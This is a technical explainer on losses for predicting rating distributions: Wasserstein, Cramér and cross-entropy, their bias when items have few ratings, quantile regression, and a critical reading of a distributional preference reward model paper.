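Some of the improvement may come from the entropy term and not from transport itself. The experiment used distances between tags raised to the 13th power and $\varepsilon=1/50$. With these settings, taken at face value, the transport part of the loss for an image with a single true tag is lowest when a tag at distance 0.7 gets 62% as much probability as the true one and a tag at distance 1 gets practically none. The loss therefore spreads each label over its near-synonyms. A developer could also do this by softening the labels and training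 with cross-entropy, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

### Mixed losses and warm starts

Frogner and colleagues found that the combined loss predicted tags best. Bellemare and colleagues note that Montavon and colleagues (2016) also needed a mixture of KL and Wasserstein losses in other work, and suspect that the cause was bias from sampled targets. The weak gradient after the softmax is another possible reason. With a KL weight of $\alpha$, the gradient of the mixture is

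$$q_k\Big(g_k-\sum_jq_jg_j\Big)+\alpha\,(q_k-p_k)$$

In the two-answer example, setting $\alpha=0.1$ raises the gradient's magnitude from 0.001 to 0.051 at a prediction of 0.001. Close to the target, the KL part shrinks and the Wasserstein part dominates, so the mixture still has a kink and needs a decreasing step size.

If the model can match a known target, both parts of the loss are lowest at the same prediction, and $\alpha$ affects only the speed of training. Otherwise $\alpha$ also affects what the model learns, though not always gradually. In the earlier example where outcomes 1 and 10 had to have the same probability $s$, $W_1$ was lowest at $s=0.1$ and KL at $s=0.25$. Just above $s=0.1$, the Wasserstein part rises by 7 per unit of $s$ and the KL part falls by $3.75\alpha$ per unit. The best $s$ therefore stays at 0.1 until $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.9, then moves towards 0.25, reaching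 0.17 at $\alpha=5$. A developer who tries only small values of $\alpha$ could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

Later work changed how Sinkhorn losses are built, but there is still reason to mix them with cross-entropy. Debiasing removes the blur, and the gradient formula of Feydy and colleagues reduces the computation needed for training, but neither stops the softmax from shrinking the gradient. Chung and colleagues' loss with softened targets also keeps ordinary cross-entropy as its main term.

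The other simple remedy is a warm start, in which the developer trains with cross-entropy until few predictions are confidently wrong, then switches to $W_1$ with a smaller step size. In the two-answer example, $W_1$ has the larger gradient once the prediction passes 0.293, so switching after that point loses no speed. Unlike a mixture, a warm start leaves $W_1$ as the only loss at the end of training, so a model that cannot match the target converges to the Wasserstein compromise. But the final loss lacks KL's protection for small groups whose answers lie close to more common ones.

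## What goes wrong when each item has only a few ratings, and what avoids it?

Most of the examples so far compare a prediction with the true share of raters who hold each view. Training data almost never contains that share, because preference datasets usually have only a few ratings per item, often just one. If a developer computes $W_1$ against such small samples and averages it over the dataset, the loss is lowest at the wrong prediction, even with unlimited items and a model that could represent the target exactly.

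### The bias with one rating, and with five

Suppose 70% of a population approve a response, each item has one rater, and the model predicts an approval share of $q$. With a distance of 1 between the two answers, $W_1$ is $1-q$ if the rater approves and $q$ if the rater rejects. The average loss is

$$0.7(1-q)+0.3q=0.7-0.4q$$

The average loss keeps falling as the predicted approval rate $q$ rises to 1. It is 0.42 at the correct prediction of 0.7 and 0.30 at a prediction of unanimous approval. Training on single votes with $W_1$ therefore has the same effect as training on majority labels.

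With several ratings per item, the loss is $|\hat p-q|$, where $\hat p$ is the share of that item's raters who approve. Raising $q$ increases the loss on items with $\hat p$ below $q$ and reduces it on items with $\hat p$ above $q$, so the slope of the average loss is

$$\Pr(\hat p<q)-\Pr(\hat p>q)$$

The slope changes sign at the median of $\hat p$, so the average loss is lowest there. This median can differ from the true share, which is the mean of $\hat p$. When five raters are drawn from this population, three or fewer approve 47% of the time and four or fewer approve 83% of the time, so the median is four out of five. Predicting 0.8 therefore gives the lowest average loss, 0.167, compared with 0.173 for predicting the true share.

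| Ratings per item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction under $W_1$ when 70% approve | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The error can go in either direction, as the value for two ratings shows. With $m$ ratings it is always smaller than $1/m$, because the median number of approvals is one of the whole numbers on either side of $0.7m$. When opinions are lopsided, the error usually removes the minority. If the true share is $p$, all $m$ raters approve with probability $p^m$, and the best prediction is 1 whenever $p^m$ exceeds one half. With four ratings, this happens when true approval is above 84%, so if 15% of people would reject a response, the model learns that nobody would.

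With only a few ratings per item, the expected loss has its minimum in the wrong place, and adding more items only brings the average loss closer to that expected loss. Collecting more ratings per item helps because it concentrates $\hat p$ around the true share, which changes the expected loss.

Even when trained on exact approval shares, a model that minimizes $W_1$ can be miscalibrated if it cannot tell items apart. Suppose it gives one prediction to a group of items, of which 60% have a true approval of 0.9 and 40% have 0.1. The prediction that minimizes $W_1$ is 0.9, the median share. Minimizing cross-entropy instead gives 0.58, which is calibrated because it matches the average approval across the group.

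On a longer scale, the bias removes the spread altogether when each item has one rating. If the rating is $y$, only one transport plan exists, and averaging its cost over raters gives

$$\sum_j q_jc_j,\qquad c_j=\mathbb{E}\,|y-j|$$

This loss is linear in the predicted probabilities, so it is minimized by putting all the probability on the rating with the lowest average distance $c_j$, which is the median rating. For the target $(0.1,0.1,0.1,0.1,0.6)$, the average distances from ratings 1 to 5 are 3.0, 2.2, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0. A model that predicts only 5s has a loss of 1.0, while the correct distribution has a loss of 1.4. Squaring the distances would move the prediction to the rating nearest the mean, which is 4, but that rating would still get all the probability. If all labels are equally far apart, the best prediction is the most common label.

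### Three results and a definition

Bellemare and colleagues prove three things about $W_1$ and votes with two options. The average sample loss and the true loss generally have different minima. For any number $m$ of ratings per item, there is a target with some disagreement for which the prediction that minimizes the average sample loss has none, as in the 84% case. For any $m$, there are also a target and a prediction for which the average slope from samples differs from the true slope by at least $2e^{-2}$, or about 0.27.

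For example, suppose an item has five ratings, a true approval share of 0.8 and a predicted share of 0.9. The prediction is too high, so the true slope of the loss is $+1$ and training should lower the prediction. But all five raters approve 33% of the time, and the slope in those samples is $-1$, so the average slope is only 0.34.

More ratings still help, even though the gradient result holds for any number of them. The same paper shows that for a fixed target and prediction, the sampled gradient converges to the true one as ratings accumulate. Some predictions always have badly wrong slopes, but they move closer to the target as the number of ratings $m$ grows. They lie within about $1/m$ of the target when the true share is near 0 or 1, and within about $1/\sqrt m$ when it is one half.

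A proper loss avoids these problems because, by definition, its average over random samples from the target is lowest when the prediction equals the target. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, extend this definition from single observations to samples of any fixed size and show that $W_1$ doesn't meet it. In their example, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Measured against one random observation, a forecast that is always 0.5 has a lower average $W_1$ (1/4) than the correct distribution (1/3). In their simulations, a forecast with as many evenly spaced values as there are observations also had a lower average $W_1$ than the correct distribution for every sample size up to 25. They conclude that $W_1$ encourages forecasts with too little spread.

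Bellemare and colleagues ask for unbiased sample gradients, meaning that the slope of the sample loss, averaged over samples, equals the slope of the true loss. A loss with this property is proper, because two functions with the same slope everywhere differ only by a constant and so reach their minimum at the same point.

Cross-entropy has the property because it is linear in the target. Averaging $-\sum_i\hat p_i\log q_i$ over samples simply replaces each sampled share with the true one, whatever the number of ratings. With one vote per item, the average loss is $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$, whose slope is

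$$-\frac{0.7}{q}+\frac{0.3}{1-q}$$

and this is zero at $q=0.7$. Forward KL has the same minimum. (The formula that Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print for KL has the forecast first, but the result applies to the version with the target first. With the forecast first, KL is infinite whenever the forecast gives some probability to an answer that nobody in the sample chose.)

The previous section's fixes for weak gradients don't remove the bias. With one vote per item, the mixed loss $W_1+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ is lowest at 0.94 when $\alpha=0.1$ and at 0.77 when $\alpha=1$. A warm start with cross-entropy brings the model to 0.7, but switching to $W_1$ then pushes it towards 1. The debiased Sinkhorn divergence removes the blur caused by the entropy term, but it removes the sampling bias only when $\varepsilon$ is large.

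The bias also affects evaluation. On a test set with five ratings per item, a model that predicts 0.8 would have a better average $W_1$ than one that correctly predicts 0.7. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend ranking models with a divergence that is proper at the sample size used.

### Squaring the differences

The average of $|\hat p-q|$ is lowest at the median of $\hat p$, but the average of $(\hat p-q)^2$ is lowest at the mean, which equals the true share for any number of ratings. The Cramér distance therefore replaces the absolute differences between cumulative sums with squares:

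$$\mathrm{Cr}(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(F_p(k)-F_q(k)\big)^2$$

With one vote per item and 70% approval, its average is

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2=(q-0.7)^2+0.21$$

The minimum is at 0.7, and the remaining 0.21 is the raters' disagreement. On a longer scale, the same argument applies to each threshold. For $m$ independent ratings with sampled cumulative shares $\hat F$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\hat F(k)-F_q(k)\big)^2=\big(F_p(k)-F_q(k)\big)^2+\frac{F_p(k)\,(1-F_p(k))}{m}$$

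The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the average loss is lowest at the true distribution. An evaluator with $m \geq 2$ ratings per item can also correct a test score for rating noise by subtracting $\hat F(k)(1-\hat F(k))/(m-1)$ at each threshold.

Only squaring the error recovers the true probability of 0.70. If we raise the error to a power $r>1$, the best prediction $q$ from single votes satisfies $(q/(1-q))^{r-1}=7/3$, which gives 0.84 for $r=1.5$, 0.70 for $r=2$ and 0.60 for $r=3$. Bellemare and colleagues prove more generally that, among powers of the difference between cumulative distributions, only the square has unbiased sample gradients.

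Forecasters have long used this loss under other names. For ordered categories and a single observed result it is the ranked probability score, which appeared earlier in the football example. For numbers it is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), with an integral in place of the sum. The CRPS can also take the form

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(q,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the prediction. The first term is $W_1$ between the prediction and the single observed value. The second lowers the loss of predictions that are spread out, and $W_1$ has nothing like it. In the approve/reject example, the second term is $q(1-q)$, and subtracting it from $0.7-0.4q$ gives the quadratic above.

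The Cramér distance still makes its own compromise when the model can't match the target. In the constrained example, where rewards of 1 and 10 must have the same probability $s$, the loss is

$$(2s-0.5)^2+9(s-0.1)^2$$

which is lowest at $s=3.8/26\approx0.146$. With $W_1$ and one rating per item, the average loss is $1.4+7.2s$, so the best prediction puts all its probability on zero.

| Loss | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 10 | Mean reward | True $W_1$ |
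|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Target) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Forward KL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.35 |
| $W_1$, full target | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| $W_1$, one rating per item | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Cramér, any number of ratings | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.61 | 0.62 |

A developer who wants a low true $W_1$ but has only one rating per item should therefore not minimise the sampled $W_1$. Doing so gives a larger true $W_1$ error than minimising KL, while minimising the Cramér distance gives less than half of KL's error.

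### Categories without a single order

The energy distance extends the Cramér distance to outcomes that don't lie on one line. It is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X,Y)-\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X')-\mathbb{E}\,d(Y,Y')$$

where $X,X'$ come from the prediction, $Y,Y'$ come from the target and $d$ is the distance between outcomes. On a line, it is exactly twice the Cramér distance. For a single vote $y$ and a cost matrix $C$, the corresponding loss is

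$$\sum_jC_{yj}q_j-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}q_iC_{ij}q_j$$

Computing it takes about $K^2$ multiplications and doesn't require finding a transport plan. If all labels are equally far apart, it reduces to half the Brier score (the sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities). The Brier score is also a proper loss, and half of it is related to total variation as the Cramér distance is to $W_1$.

For the formula to produce a proper loss, the cost matrix must satisfy $\sum_{i,j}a_iC_{ij}a_j \le 0$ for any numbers $a_i$ that add up to zero, according to Thorarinsdottir and colleagues. Ordinary transport doesn't need this condition. Distances along a scale and straight-line distances between points satisfy it, but a matrix filled in by hand may not, so a designer should check it.

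Meeting the condition still doesn't guarantee that the loss detects every error. The combined distance from the earlier example adds the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness, so the energy distance is a sum of two parts, one for each attribute. Both parts are zero for the model that predicted the right shares for each attribute but paired them wrongly. Its loss is therefore no higher than for a perfect prediction, although $W_1$ with the same distance is positive. Straight-line distance, $\sqrt{(h_i-h_j)^2+\lambda^2(s_i-s_j)^2}$, avoids this, giving an energy distance of 0.76 when $\lambda=1$.

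### Quantile regression

A model can also output $N$ reward values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, each with probability $1/N$, instead of outputting probabilities. The values that minimise $W_1$ to the target are its quantiles at the levels $1/(2N),\,3/(2N),\dots$, the midpoints of $N$ equal slices. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) shows that this change of output doesn't by itself remove the bias. When $W_1$ is computed from one observed reward $y$, it is the average of $|y-\theta_i|$. Averaged over many such rewards, this loss is smallest when every $\theta_i$ is at the median, so the model predicts no spread.

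The remedy is to give each output its own loss. For a level $\tau$, the pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y-\theta)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-\theta)&\text{if } y\ge\theta\\(1-\tau)\,(\theta-y)&\text{if } y<\theta\end{cases}$$

(The formula in the paper matches this, but its description swaps the two weights.) Averaged over ratings, the slope of the pinball loss is $(1-\tau)\Pr(y<\theta)-\tau\Pr(y>\theta)$, which changes sign where a share $\tau$ of ratings lies below $\theta$. At $\tau=0.9$, the loss penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as much per unit as one that is too high, so the best estimate has 90% of ratings below it. The sum of the pinball losses has the same minimiser as $W_1$, and because each loss is an average over ratings, one rating per item is enough. Bellemare and colleagues had left open whether any practical procedure could minimise the Wasserstein distance without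 bias, and Dabney and colleagues present quantile regression as the answer.

Suppose the target distribution has rewards of 0, 1 and 10 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Ten outputs match it exactly, as five 0s, four 1s and one 10. Four outputs would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, which miss the reward of 10 and have a mean of 0.5 instead of 1.4. A developer who cares about rare extreme rewards therefore needs enough outputs to represent them.

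Dabney and colleagues developed the method for reinforcement learning on Atari games. In distributional reinforcement learning, a program predicts the whole distribution of its future score after each action, and they had theoretical reasons to measure errors in that distribution with the Wasserstein distance. An earlier program, C51, assigned probabilities to fixed scores and trained them with KL. The quantile program, QR-DQN, raised the median result across the games by 33% over C51. This is limited evidence for Wasserstein training, because QR-DQN changed the form of the output as well as the loss, and the version that achieved the 33% gain smooths the pinball loss around zero, so its minimisers are no longer exact quantiles. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extended the approach to a network that takes the level $\tau$ as an input and returns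 the quantile. Reward models for language models have since used quantile outputs too.

In *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lhéritier and Bondoux (2021) prove that, at fixed quantile levels, the same set of $N$ values minimizes both the Cramér distance and $W_1$. They also prove that the gradients of the Cramér and pinball losses point in the same direction as long as the outputs stay in order. A network can break that condition, for example by predicting a 40% quantile below its 30% quantile. When the target also consists of $N$ values, their algorithm for the Cramér loss takes on the order of $N\log N$ operations, compared with $N^2$ for the pinball loss.

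### Experiments with single labels

Bellemare and colleagues tested the bias on their constrained three-outcome example. They trained the model by gradient descent from ten random starting points, using either the full target or a few sampled outcomes at each step, and measured the true $W_1$. Training on small samples did not find reasonable solutions, and with one sample per step the result was worse than the KL solution. The Cramér solution had a much lower $W_1$ than the KL solution.

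Their larger test predicts the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011, from 90 measurements of its sound. Each song has one correct year, so every target is a single observation. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to output a probability for each of the 90 years, using KL, $W_1$ or Cramér as the loss. Training ran for 40 passes through the data at each of three batch sizes. The Cramér loss gave the lowest root mean squared error (8.89 years, comparable to a network trained directly on squared error) and the lowest Wasserstein loss on the test songs. KL had a slightly better log-likelihood. The network trained with $W_1$ learned slowly and did significantly worse.

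The paper attributes this to biased gradients, but its own measurements suggest another cause. The Wasserstein loss on test songs compares each prediction with a single year, and the $W_1$ network was trained to minimise this same loss. Bias would make that network bad at matching the true distribution, but it should still have scored best on this measure. Since it didn't, slow optimisation probably explains much of the gap. Larger batches helped the $W_1$ network somewhat, and the paper suggests that combining similar songs may have reduced the bias. But when the loss is computed separately for each song, a larger batch reduces the noise in the gradient and leaves the bias unchanged. The Cramér loss also beat $W_1$ on the sampled Wasserstein loss in an experiment where a model predicted the brightness of each pixel in photographs of faces. Both experiments are good evidence that the Cramér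 loss is easier to train with, but they don't isolate the effect of bias.

### Image ratings

Researchers who predict ratings of photographs were early users of squared losses. Hou, Yu and Samaras introduced one in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They sorted the aesthetic scores of 8,458 training images into ten bins and trained networks to predict the bin. Networks trained with their loss ranked 1,000 test images significantly better than those trained with cross-entropy or regression on the score. Each image was labelled with one bin, so a loss based on unsquared $W_1$ would have favoured predictions with no spread.

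Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *NIMA*, used the idea to predict full histograms of ratings. Their main dataset has about 255,000 photographs, each with ratings from 1 to 10 by about 200 people on average. They replaced the last layer of a standard image network with ten softmax outputs and trained on

$$\left(\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N|F_p(k)-F_q(k)|^r\right)^{1/r},\qquad r=2$$

They call this squared earth mover's distance, but the formula takes a square root at the end, and *KonIQ-10k* (2019) describes the loss in the same way. The root matters for small samples. With two categories, it turns the squared error back into an absolute error, which restores the full bias. With 200 ratings per image, the bias is negligible, at less than 0.005 for a two-way share. A developer who copies this loss for responses with three ratings each should remove the root.

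The average ratings predicted by NIMA's best network had a correlation of 0.64 with the real averages, but its predicted standard deviations had a correlation of only 0.23 with the real ones. Even with a distributional loss and 200 ratings per photograph, the network did not predict well which photographs people disagreed about. The paper's tables compare different networks and earlier methods, so they don't show how much the loss contributed.

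### Is the Cramér distance "strictly superior"?

Bellemare and colleagues call the Cramér distance "strictly superior to the Wasserstein metric for machine learning applications", partly based on their work with image generators. In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to produce images while a second network, the critic, learns to distinguish them from real ones and provides the generator's loss. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) fill a gap in the original proof that the energy distance gives unbiased gradients. They also show that once the critic learns from samples, the generator's gradients are biased under both the energy and Wasserstein distances, so the advantage disappears. The original Cramér generator also used a simplified loss that can be zero for two different distributions.

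Their experiments gave mixed results. On pictures of bedrooms, with a small critic, the Cramér generator scored 122 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, against 293 for the Wasserstein one (lower is better). With a large critic, the Wasserstein generator did better, scoring 41 against 54, and it was also slightly better on faces, with 29 against 31. Preference models with fixed answers have no critic, so these results have little bearing on them, but they contradict a claim about machine learning in general.

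For preference data, the more important objection is that squaring gives relatively less weight to errors involving little probability. Halving the misplaced probability halves $W_1$ but cuts the Cramér distance to a quarter. If a model predicts only 5s and misses the 2% of raters who give a 1, $W_1$ is 0.08 and the Cramér distance is 0.0016. Moving 10% of raters by one step gives a $W_1$ of 0.10 and a Cramér distance of 0.01. The two errors are similar under $W_1$, but the second is about six times as large under Cramér. The Cramér distance therefore penalizes missing a small group even less than $W_1$ does, relative to other errors, though unlike sampled $W_1$ it still has its minimum at the group's true share.

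Squaring also weakens the guarantee on the average reward. Differences between cumulative shares never exceed 1, so squaring can't increase them and the Cramér distance is never larger than $W_1$. (*Statistical Error Bounds for Generative Solvers of Chaotic PDEs* (2026) proves a looser limit of $2W_1$.) In the other direction, on a scale with $K$ equally spaced ratings,

$$W_1(p,q)\le\sqrt{(K-1)\,\mathrm{Cr}(p,q)}$$

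On a five-point scale, a Cramér distance of 0.01 therefore means the mean rating can be wrong by at most 0.20, which is prediction B's error. When rewards are unbounded, the Cramér distance doesn't limit the error in the mean. For example, if the model puts 1% of the probability 1,000 units too low, the mean is wrong by 10, but the Cramér distance is only 0.1.

The Cramér loss fixes only one of the two gradient problems from the previous section. Its slope shrinks to zero at the target, so predictions don't jump back and forth. But when the model is confidently wrong, its gradient through the softmax is as small as that of $W_1$. If half of raters approve and the model predicts 0.001, both losses have a gradient of only about 0.001 in size.

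### Language models

One way to strengthen the weak gradient is to add cross-entropy. Both losses are proper, so any positive mixture of them is lowest at the true distribution, even with one rating per item. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) trains a judge with such a mixture. The judge compares a response with a scoring rubric's written description of each level and outputs a probability for every level. Its loss is cross-entropy plus the ranked probability score, both computed against one correct level per example. The ranked probability score is much smaller, so *RubriX* multiplies it by the ratio of the two losses' running averages to make them contribute about equally. On rubrics that were not in the training data, the judge chose the correct level 75.4% of the time, against 49.8% for Qwen3-8B, the language model it was built on, with prompting alone. This comparison measures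 the effect of the whole training procedure, not of the ranked probability score alone.

The evidence from other recent work is also indirect. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) uses a squared earth mover's loss to score advertisements from 1 to 5, because cross-entropy ignores the order of the scores. The researchers tested whether modelling the full distribution of labels improved on a single expected score, and kept only the single score. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in the competition on annotator disagreement, tried fine-tuning RoBERTa with the unsquared loss, which equals $W_1$. The team doubted that it would generalise, because small errors could spread across neighbouring labels. Sampling bias would be another reason for doubt when items have few annotators.

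The most direct comparison favours cross-entropy. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) trained a language model to predict numbers digit by digit, with one exact label per example, and compared losses over the same 2,250 updates. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by CRPS for every method, yet training with cross-entropy gave a slightly lower CRPS on test data (0.2165) than training with the CRPS itself (0.2197). The gap is only 1.5%, and CRPS training was at a disadvantage because it used two random thresholds per example out of 9,999, which makes its gradient noisier. A five-point scale has only four thresholds, so a reward model could compute the loss exactly.

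## What happened when a preference reward model was trained with this loss?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, used a transport loss to train their Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM), then used DPRM to train three language models. In their tests, these models beat models trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. It is much less clear that the transport loss caused the improvement. A version of DPRM trained with cross-entropy did nearly as well, and the paper doesn't report how accurately either version predicted the distribution of ratings on new responses.

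### Six categories and their costs

DPRM predicts what share of raters would put a response in each of six categories. Each category has a fixed reward:

| | Category | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| 2 | Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| 3 | Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| 4 | Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| 5 | Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| 6 | Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

The cost of moving probability between two categories is the difference between their rewards, so moving it from category 1 to category 6 costs 4 per unit. These costs place all six categories on one line, and $W_1$ therefore reduces to cumulative sums. If $\Delta_i$ is the target share of category $i$ minus the predicted share,

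$$W_1=0.5\,|\Delta_1|+1.5\,|\Delta_1+\Delta_2|+0.5\,|\Delta_5+\Delta_6|+1.5\,|\Delta_6|$$

Li and colleagues describe a general transport solver instead, and point out that it is fast enough for six categories.

Categories 3 and 4 have the same reward, so moving probability between them doesn't change the loss. Suppose every rater calls a response unhelpful and harmless, as they might if it refused to explain how to make a weapon. If DPRM predicts that every rater will call it helpful and harmful, its loss is zero. Cross-entropy would be very large for the same mistake. Many different predictions therefore minimize DPRM's loss, and training doesn't favor the correct one.

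This doesn't affect the expected reward, which is −1 either way. But it means a developer can't rely on DPRM's separate predictions for these two categories, for example to flag responses that many people would find harmful. Penalizing changes to the harmlessness rating, while leaving the rewards alone, would fix this.

### The argument against cross-entropy

The paper motivates its loss with an example. Suppose 90% of people put a response in category 1 and 10% put it in category 2. One model instead puts the 10% in category 3, and another puts it in category 6. The transport cost is 0.15 for the first model and 0.35 for the second, whereas cross-entropy is the same for both.

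Cross-entropy is the same for both predictions, but only because it is infinite. Each model gives zero probability to category 2, which a tenth of people chose. A softmax can't output an exact zero, so a more realistic version leaves 0.1% on category 2 and puts 9.9% on the wrong category. Cross-entropy is then 0.786 for both predictions, and the point about distance still holds.

In the realistic version, cross-entropy also has an advantage. It doesn't measure which of the two errors is worse, but it corrects both much faster than the Wasserstein loss does. The cross-entropy gradient for the logit of category 2 has a magnitude of 0.099. The magnitude of the Wasserstein gradient for that logit is at most the greatest cost times the predicted probability, a product of about 0.004.

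The paper then states a general lemma. Take a target distribution and move a small amount $\varepsilon$ of probability from category $i$ to either category $m$ or category $n$. According to the lemma, cross-entropy is the same after either move, while the transport loss differs. To check this, write $p_m$ for the target share of the category that receives the probability. The prediction for that category becomes $p_m+\varepsilon$, which lowers cross-entropy by

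$$p_m\log\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{p_m}\right)$$

The reduction grows with $p_m$, so the two moves have equal cross-entropy only if $m$ and $n$ have equal target shares.

For example, let the target be $(0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0, 0, 0.05)$. Moving 0.05 from category 1 to category 2 gives a forward KL of 0.006, and moving it to category 6 gives 0.018. Cross-entropy therefore ranks the second error as worse, as the transport loss does. If we swap the target shares of categories 2 and 6, cross-entropy reverses its ranking, although calling a good response unhelpful and harmful is still the more serious mistake. A correct version of the lemma would be that cross-entropy depends on how common the receiving category is and ignores that category's meaning.

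The other half of the lemma also has an exception. With these rewards, the transport loss is the same whether probability moves from category 1 to category 3 or to category 4, so it too fails to distinguish some pairs of errors.

### Simulated raters

Li and colleagues used a commercial language model to rate the responses, because hiring a large and varied group of people to rate thousands of them is expensive. The responses came from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which a human had marked one response in each pair as better. They used 12,000 pairs, 8,000 about helpfulness and 4,000 about harmlessness. Each response got its own target distribution, which made 24,000 targets.

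The commercial model first estimated how a broad range of people would divide between the six categories for the chosen response. Its prompt for the rejected response included that estimate and an instruction to expect this response to be worse. The estimates therefore reflect the original human choice, even if a real population would have split evenly or preferred the other response. This works against the project's aim, which was to avoid treating one annotator's taste as everyone's.

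The model then played a series of characters, such as an impulsive teenager, a responsible chief executive and an eccentric artist, and each character put the response in one category. The researchers used these votes to update the first estimate. They describe this as updating a beta distribution, which represents uncertainty about a single share. With six categories, the natural extension is the Dirichlet distribution, and the abstract of *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* for a workshop at the ICML conference mentions a categorical distribution with a Bayesian updater instead. In the standard form of such an update, the new share is

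$$p_i=\frac{n_0\pi_i+c_i}{n_0+m}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the first estimate, $c_i$ is the number of characters who chose category $i$, $m$ is the total number of characters, and $n_0$ says how many votes the first estimate is worth. Suppose the first estimate is 80% for category 1 and 20% for category 2, with a weight of 10 votes. If two of five characters choose category 1, two choose category 2 and one chooses category 3, the target becomes 67%, 27% and 7%.

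The method makes it easy to update targets when preferences change, or to represent a different population by changing the characters. But the targets depend on which characters are included, so adding a second scientist would change them. In one example from the paper, the model compared two answers about the rules of horseshoes. It preferred the one with detailed measurements when playing a strict scientist, and the shorter one when playing a machine-learning engineer. People could plausibly disagree for these reasons, but the example doesn't measure what share of people would choose each answer.

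A final step smooths any target that puts all its probability on one category, for example by changing $(1,0,0,0,0,0)$ to $(0.999,0.001,0,0,0,0)$. Ordinary label smoothing spreads a little probability over all the categories, which would mark some harmless responses as harmful. The researchers instead move that probability to the next most likely category, and prove that this changes the target less in transport distance. With a smoothing strength of $\alpha$, ordinary smoothing moves a category 1 target a distance of $1.83\alpha$, while their method moves it $0.42\alpha$.

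The proof assumes that the next most likely category is the closest in transport distance. For a response that everyone finds unhelpful but harmless, the closest category is "helpful, harmful", at zero distance. Applied literally, the rule would relabel a harmless response as slightly harmful, which it was meant to avoid. The amounts are too small to matter much in training, but a single tie in the reward table can still undermine an argument that relies on transport distance.

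### Training the reward model

The reward model was a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open language model from Meta, with an extra layer that outputs the six shares. The researchers trained it for 20 passes through the data in batches of 12 and kept the checkpoint that performed best in evaluation. They call this main version "OT". They also trained a version with cross-entropy and a third, "W", with a "Wasserstein distance loss".

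The appendix distinguishes W from OT only in general terms, by describing the Wasserstein distance as the special case of optimal transport whose costs are powers of a distance. But the costs in OT are already distances, so the two losses would be identical with a power of 1. W must therefore use a different power, different costs or a different solver, and the paper doesn't specify which.

Because $W_1$ pulls predictions towards the median, it can also mislead the policy when the reward model can't tell responses apart. Suppose raters unanimously put 60% of a group of similar-looking responses in category 1 and the other 40% in category 6. The transport loss leads the model to predict category 1 for all of them, with a reward of 1, while cross-entropy leads to the group's true average reward of −0.6. Training a policy on the first prediction would not discourage these responses, although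 40% of them are in the worst category.

### From six shares to one reward

The policies were OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion. The researchers trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the policy, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, with a limit on the size of each change. PPO needs one number per response, so DPRM averages the category rewards, weighted by the predicted shares $q_i$:

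$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{6}q_ir_i$$

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy is then subtracted, as in ordinary RLHF.

PPO uses only this average, so the spread that DPRM learned to predict has no further effect on the policy. For example, a response that half of people put in category 1 and half in category 6 gets −1, the same as a response that everyone finds unhelpful but harmless. The researchers mention training the policy on the whole predicted distribution as future work.

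The transport loss can still help here, because the error in expected reward is never larger than $W_1$ when costs are reward differences. But a simpler model could predict the expected reward directly, trained with squared error on the averages of the same 24,000 targets. The experiments don't include that model, so they can't show that predicting a distribution was useful for training a policy.

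The paper offers a theorem to connect the average reward with the population's preferences: one response has a higher expected reward than another exactly when its predicted distribution is closer to the ideal, in which everyone calls the response helpful and harmless. Only one transport plan leads to that ideal, since all probability has to end in category 1. The distance is therefore

$$W_1(q,\text{ideal})=\sum_i q_i(1-r_i)=1-r$$

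The theorem restates the definition of expected reward as a distance. It holds for any six predicted shares, however the model was trained, and so gives no reason to prefer a transport loss to cross-entropy. It also fails for $W_2$ as usually defined. If 51% of raters choose category 1 and 49% choose category 6, the expected reward is −0.96, and $W_2$ to the ideal is 2.8. A response that everyone puts in category 3 has a lower expected reward, −1, but a $W_2$ of only 2. (The paper's definition applies the root without first raising the costs to a power, which avoids the problem.)

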